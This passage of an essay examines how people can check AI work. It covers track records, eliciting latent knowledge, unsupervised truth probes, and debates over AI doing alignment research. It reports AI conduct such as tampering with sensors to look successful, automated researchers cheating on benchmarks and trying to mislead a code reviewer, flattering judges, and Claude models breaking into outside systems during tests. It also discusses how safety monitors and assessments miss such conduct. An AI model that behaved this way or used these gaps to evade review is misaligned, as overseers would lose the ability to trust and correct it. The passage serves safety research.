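Fiction is also a favourable case, because a story that readers prefer is more or less a better story. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call this kind of advantage in judging over producing *aesthetic*. They distinguish it from the computational kind, where a check can confirm the right answer. A research report can have a clear structure, cite good sources, discuss its limitations and still reach a false conclusion. If everyone who writes or applies the rubric shares the misconception behind that conclusion, no criterion will catch the error, however often the criteria change.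 Motwani and colleagues propose extending their method to long research tasks by judging the choice of sources first, then the synthesis, then the final report, but they have not tested this yet.

### A record of correct answers

Some answers can't be checked today but can be checked later, such as predictions of whether a drug will pass its trial or what inflation will be next year. A system that keeps getting these right builds a track record, and we can use simple arithmetic to work out how much evidence of its reliability that record provides.

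Suppose a system answers 300 questions and gets every one right. If its true error rate were 1% or higher, the chance of such a run would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no more than about 1%. In general, n correct answers in a row put the upper limit at about 3/n, so a limit of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 correct answers. If the system makes one mistake, the 1% limit takes about 470 answers instead of about 300.

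A 1% error rate allows for ten mistakes in 1,000 decisions, which may be fine for sales forecasts but is far too many if one mistake could cause a disaster.

The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. If all 300 forecasts depend on whether a recession arrives, they amount to little more than one forecast. Selection weakens the evidence too. A developer who tries out 20 systems, each of which errs 1% of the time, has a 63% chance of seeing at least one perfect record over 300 answers. A record is also evidence only about the version that produced it, so the count restarts at zero after retraining unless there is some other reason to think the system's reliability has not changed.

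The hardest condition to meet is that future questions resemble past ones. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of an AI weather reporter that relies on a station whose wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". While the gauge works, a reporter that repeats its reading and one that works out the wind from all the station's measurements can give the same 300 correct answers. Once the gauge jams, the first reporter is wrong on every windy day. The statistics were sound for days with a working gauge, but no one could have used the record to tell the two reporters apart.

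A track record covers only questions that people could check, so it may be a poor guide to questions they will never be able to check. Forecasts for next month get quick feedback and have many precedents, while forecasts of a new policy's effects over 50 years have neither. A system that could detect which of its answers someone would later check might also be reliable only on those. A track record is therefore most useful where the same kind of question recurs, as in weather forecasting or routine diagnosis.

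### What the model itself believes

A record is also worthless if the people who keep it never learn the true answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider an AI system that plans actions whose results look good on camera, some of which might tamper with the camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of a system that guards a diamond in a vault, using sensors and traps that its owners can't follow. The owners train it in millions of simulated burglaries, rewarding it whenever the camera shows the diamond at the end, until its success rate appears to be 100%. A system that had learned to let thieves tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens would have the same record.

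The system may well know where the diamond is, since it has to predict the effects of its actions. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of getting a system to report what it knows in such cases. An obvious approach is to add a second network, the *reporter*, which reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The owners train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

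This training can produce two different kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* reports what the system has worked out. A *human simulator* predicts what a person looking at the camera image would believe, and reports that.

| What happened | Camera image | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief took it in plain view | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
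| A thief took it and covered the lens with a photograph | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

As with the earlier question about Alice's feelings, both reporters score perfectly wherever the owners can judge the answer. If the photograph fools an owner, that owner's label favours the simulator. Careful labelling avoids that mistake, but the labels still don't favour the translator.

Christiano and colleagues considered about a dozen remedies and looked for a way each could fail. One remedy was to have someone stage thefts that fool ordinary observers and label them correctly. That would penalise a reporter that imitates ordinary observers, but the reporter could learn to imitate the cleverer person who staged the thefts, and would then be wrong about any trick that person could not think of.

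Training could instead favour simpler reporters, on the grounds that translating one fact should be simpler than simulating a human mind. But if the system represents the vault atom by atom, picking out "the diamond" may be more complicated than the simulation.

A third idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the system's internal state, since a simulator can ignore that state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the simulator uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the camera image. Its answers then vary with the state without reporting what the state represents.

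These counterexamples show that a remedy could fail, but not that it probably would. Friedl and colleagues have since proved a general version, which says that if a training method depends only on a system's behaviour, no amount of feedback can guarantee an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. Such a method can't distinguish between two reporters that give the same answers throughout training, and one of them may be simulating whatever process evaluated the answers.

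The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it has no bearing on how often training would produce a simulator in practice. Some researchers are trying to make that less likely. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method that shows the model evaluations of varying quality during training, each labeled with its quality, and then asks the model in use to satisfy an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator appears in training, so the model has to extrapolate. It might extrapolate to the truth, or to a judge slightly better than the best one it has seen.

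The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internal activity. One of these, *contrast-consistent search*, works without being given any correct answers. Researchers take a question such as "Is this claim true?", add "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and record the model's internal activity for each. They then search for a pattern in that activity that gives the two copies confident and opposite values for every claim. A pattern that tracks truth should do this, because a claim and its denial can't both be true.

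A related method searches for the set of labels that is most consistent and that the model can most easily predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests the method on a task where models do better than people. Human labellers got about 60% right, while the method reached 80%, the same as training on the true labels. The method failed completely on a task in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, because it can only find distinctions that already stand out to the model, and this one did not.

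This weakness is serious because truth may not be what stands out most. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods, along with one that learned from easy labelled questions. In one experiment, the model had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem from two options. The methods did worse when a character in the prompt agreed with one option at random, because some of them picked up the character's opinion. In another experiment, the methods were meant to sort politicians' statements into true and false but mostly sorted them by political leaning.

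The researchers also tried training data in which 99% or all of the computer commands were harmless, as is usual when looking for rare sabotage. A third set of tests mixed mathematics with political opinions to see whether the methods' confidence would drop on questions with no correct answer. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. The tests used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, and newer models might do better, but the main problem is that the methods search for a consistent distinction, and truth is only one of many such distinctions.

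A few correct labels can guide the search. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that detectors trained with limited supervision also worked reasonably well on other kinds of statements and questions. But the vault problem remains, because the labels come from cases people can judge, and a detector of what people would believe would fit those labels as well as a detector of truth.

A model may not have a single belief to read. Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and later retrained them on a different cure. When asked to name the cure, the models gave the new one. When asked whether each substance was the cure, they answered yes to both, because nothing in the retraining indicated that the old answer was wrong. Even if a direct translator reported this state accurately, a doctor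 might still not know which drug to prescribe.

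## Handing AI safety research to AI

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and developers rely on it when they decide whether a new model is safe to use. If an AI system makes a mistake in this research, the mistake may stay hidden until a dangerous model is already in use. Reliable checking therefore matters more here than in mathematics or software. It is also harder, because researchers must predict how a model will behave in situations that nobody can safely stage.

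### The plan

Leike argued in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) that people can start with an AI system that is good enough at alignment research to help them find better techniques for aligning its successors. They would not have to solve the alignment problem once and for all. A year later OpenAI set up a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to try this. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team gave itself four years to work out how to align superintelligent AI. It planned to build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem.

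OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, but the plan is still one of the main proposals in the field. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sets the target that AI systems should do alignment research at least as well as people would have done it alone, and much faster. To know whether AI systems have reached that target, people must be able to tell good alignment research from bad.

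### Whether people can judge research they could not do

In the comments on Leike's post, Wentworth objected that a search for research that impresses reviewers also rewards research that fools them. Christiano replied that the size of this problem depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, he said, people recognise good work far more easily than they produce it. In some other fields, everything depends on complicated judgements, and a clever argument settles little. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle.

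Wentworth answered that checking is easy in fields with robust definitions of what they study, and that alignment doesn't have such definitions yet. Christiano thought people could recognise a good definition more easily than they could invent one. Kurt Gödel's case offers some support for this. He rejected Alonzo Church's definition of what an algorithm can compute, but Turing's convinced him. However, Gödel was one of the best logicians alive. His case shows that an expert can recognise good work in his own field, which may not be enough for the plan to work.

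Another commenter roughly guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took about a tenth of the effort that people had already spent learning what makes a cipher good, such as which attacks it must resist. That earlier research makes it fairly easy to judge a new cipher today, but alignment researchers may still have most of the equivalent research to do.

Wentworth also made a counting argument that, of all the possible ten-page documents a reviewer would accept as a good alignment proposal, nearly all are bad. Another participant gave illustrative numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work, a promising proposal picked at random has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working.

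But nobody picks proposals at random. A calculator multiplies 83 by 97 correctly every time, even though only one of the 9,000 four-digit numbers is the right answer. Christiano pointed out that the argument would apply equally to human researchers, since most of the persuasive documents a person could write are also wrong. Wentworth replied that people can observe their own thinking, so they can trust the process behind a proposal as well as the proposal itself. That is reasonable, but it shifts the dispute from how many bad documents there are to how the generator searches.

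Christiano and Wentworth eventually agreed on where they differed. Christiano summarised Wentworth's view as the claim that evaluating proposals is no easier than generating them unless the evaluator is close to perfect, and he called this obviously wrong.

The acceptance formula supports part of each position. In the earlier example, where one answer in 1,000 is right, about 2% of accepted answers are right. If the reviewer accepts 0.5% of wrong answers instead of 5%, this rises to 16%. So the reviewer's skill matters even when it is far from perfect, as Christiano held, but a much better reviewer can still accept mostly bad proposals.

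In the same thread, Leike distinguished a strong claim from a weak one. The strong claim is that people can avoid accepting any bad proposal. They may reject some good ones, but that is acceptable because a generator can always try again. If the strong claim were true, ordinary training on human approval would be enough, but Leike thought the claim was unlikely. The weak claim, about which he was generally optimistic, is that people with AI assistance are better at judging proposals than at producing them with the same assistance. Even if it is true, people may still not be good enough at judging.

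Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, argues from everyday life that people often miss faults that matter to them. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, he would usually find a fault that made his life worse and that he would have paid to fix. For example, a single-hose portable air conditioner blows air out of the window, so warm air seeps in from outside to replace it. A buyer who feels the cold air from the machine doesn't notice. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice, and Wentworth expects the same problem with AI systems that do alignment research for people who don't know what to look for.

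Commenters objected that a buyer with an imperfect chair is still much better off than someone who has to build one. The example also partly undercuts Wentworth's argument, because a determined customer can find these faults and tell everyone else. His best reply is that the stakes are higher with AI. A bad chair gives its owner a sore neck, but if human survival depends on an AI system having even one property that people can't verify, delegation is unsafe, however many other properties are easy to check.

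This reply seems right, but it also applies to alignment research by people. If nobody can recognise a good solution, a human researcher who finds one will struggle to convince anyone else. A participant in the 2022 thread raised this problem, and another answered that human proposals may contain honest mistakes but are unlikely to have been selected for looking safe when they aren't.

The difficulty also varies within alignment research. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about experimental work, because people will have to learn to evaluate similar AI-produced work in other sciences, and companies will have commercial reasons to help. He is more worried about conceptual work that resembles philosophy or forecasting, where evaluation is harder and people have a worse record.

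### Why AI mistakes may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that AI-produced alignment research could mislead people even if the AI systems aren't trying to. They assume that the first AI systems to do this research are not *scheming*, which means pursuing a hidden goal.

In their version of the plan, each generation of AI agents works with people to study the next. This work produces an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help to assess the generation after them. An overconfident assessment could therefore lead developers to rely on untrustworthy agents to assess later ones.

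Researchers can't directly test whether a powerful model would cause serious harm if it had the chance, because the test would require giving it that chance. They rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, detectors that read a model's internal activity, and experiments on models that they have deliberately made misbehave. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the powerful model, which is a fuzzy task. Physicists have often corrected bad judgements through later experiments, but a bad judgement in alignment might not be discovered until a misaligned model has been released.

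Human researchers face the same difficulty, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons to expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval favours the mistakes that reviewers miss, and AI systems make mistakes that people would not. The arguments needed to show that a superintelligent system is safe may use concepts that people can't follow. Finally, agents that share weights, data and training are likely to make the same mistakes.

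These reasons are not equally well supported. The first has experimental evidence, including the mathematics model that learned to flatter its judge with fake verdicts. The evidence for the second is mostly examples. The third is a conjecture about future systems. Reviewers could protect themselves by rejecting any argument they can't follow, but they might then reject the only solution. The fourth needs measuring, but simple arithmetic shows how much damage it could do.

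The argument should also take into account that developers can monitor AI researchers more closely than human ones. They can record everything an agent does, run it again from the same starting point and search the records for misconduct, which they can't do with a human colleague. This helps only if someone can read the records, and Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to produce so much research that reviewers will be under pressure to hurry.

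The problem could get worse if agents also design the tests they try to pass. At present, people usually choose the measure of success. If an agent proposes a measure with a hidden flaw, every later study that optimises for it will inherit the flaw.

### Ten studies that agree

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of scheming, and ten studies test for scheming. Each study clears every model that isn't scheming, but also clears a scheming model 20% of the time. All ten clear the new model.

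If the studies' errors are independent, a scheming model would get past all ten with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million, so the new model is almost certainly not scheming.

But suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case every study will clear a scheming model. If the theory is right, each study is still independently wrong about 11% of the time. Each study's overall error rate is still 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11, or about 20%, but a scheming model now gets past all ten about 10% of the time.

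| Studies that clear the model | Chance of scheming if mistakes are independent | Chance of scheming if studies share the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 4% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 9% |

When all ten studies rely on the same theory, the last eight lower the risk by only one percentage point, and two independent studies would lower it more than all ten do. If five studies relied on one theory and five on an unrelated one that is equally likely to be wrong, the chance of scheming would fall to about 1%.

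Each of the ten papers can correctly report its own 20% error rate, but multiplying those rates together is a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, in which ten papers all assume the persona selection model, a theory that explains an AI system's behaviour through the character it has learned to play.

Reviewers can allow for an assumption that several papers share if they know about it. It is easy to see when two papers use the same method for reading a model's internal activity, but other connections between papers are harder to spot. A new ability can also undermine many studies at once. If the next model learns to manipulate its own training, the findings of every paper that assumed it couldn't will become unreliable.

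Safety engineers sometimes draw a network of the evidence and estimate how each part depends on the others. This helps with dependencies that someone has noticed. An agent could instead pick out a few key papers, but then people have to trust its choice. Most versions of debate don't solve the problem either, because they break a claim into logical steps and don't combine uncertain, overlapping evidence.

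Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that people have time to check. The agent would score well if a second agent could predict the original conclusions from the new studies. People would have less to read, but if the original conclusions all rest on a false theory, the highest-scoring studies would be ones that lead to the same conclusions.

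### Ten measurable failures

AI agents have already done well on alignment problems with a reliable score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models:

- deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty
- sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken opinion
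- jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which a model obeys harmful requests in disguise or instructions hidden in its data
- power seeking and reward hacking
- social bias and violations of privacy

Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote up a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and shared the result with the others. A method's score was how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour it closed, so raising a model from 60% to 80% scored 50%. The researchers combined scores from several benchmarks using the geometric mean, which discouraged the agents from neglecting any of them. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 30%, compared with 50% for an ordinary average.

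For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations run by Petri, an AI auditing tool. The improvement didn't carry over when agents had optimised against a single benchmark. The methods reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. In runs that tested parts of the set-up on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

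Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas. Each had published on one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

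The comparison gave the agents an advantage because they could learn from each result and try again, while the people had one attempt and no feedback. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities, but people could have revised their ideas if they had seen those results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues accept these points and don't treat the result as a direct contest.

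Thirty agent runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that did not, and Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need such guidance. However, people had already made the problem measurable by choosing the failures, selecting and validating the benchmarks, and writing the rules.

The experiment closest to Leike's plan used Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of 2,400 examples that raised the model's Petri score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% score is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet had been optimising against Petri, and the score covered only the ten failures.

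Monitors confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and the researchers excluded those attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, the agent used training data that imitated the benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer who approved its code. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three attempts at the failure it addressed.

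That reviewer and the model that confirmed the cheating were also Opus 4.8, so the true rate could be higher if the model tends to overlook its own tricks. Chen and colleagues say that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one might manipulate the scoring.

They also limit their conclusion to failures that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure. Agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it. The results therefore support Leike and Christiano on the measurable part of alignment research and don't contradict Bowkis and colleagues, who are concerned with the rest. Someone still has to judge what ten improved scores imply about how a much more capable model will behave.

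### An outside check of a safety assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of an overall safety assessment. It argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

One of Anthropic's main claims is that its new models are very unlikely to have severe and widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this with its experience of earlier models and of deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the new models, and tests of them. Each line of evidence alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify "very unlikely" only if they don't share a blind spot. Anthropic mentions a possible one, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

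Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked Anthropic's assessment on behalf of METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

They accepted the report's conclusion but didn't think the report established it. They could not confirm that the models were aligned, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

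The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not investigate the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it did neither, and they did not change their conclusions.

Their work gives some support to Christiano's view, because outsiders could see where a long argument was weak without having written it. But they had no better way of finding out whether the models were misaligned. Their main reason for agreeing with Anthropic, that the models couldn't do serious harm, will also stop applying. Leike's plan needs models that are very good at research, and that claim gets harder to defend as models become more capable.

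METR has since looked at Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can check little of the evidence for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even with METR's greater access, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

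Another Anthropic investigation shows that an AI-run safety check can miss incidents. After Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests, the company used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, and reported three incidents in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the missing transcripts only because it was gathering material to send to METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged, and found no other incidents as serious.
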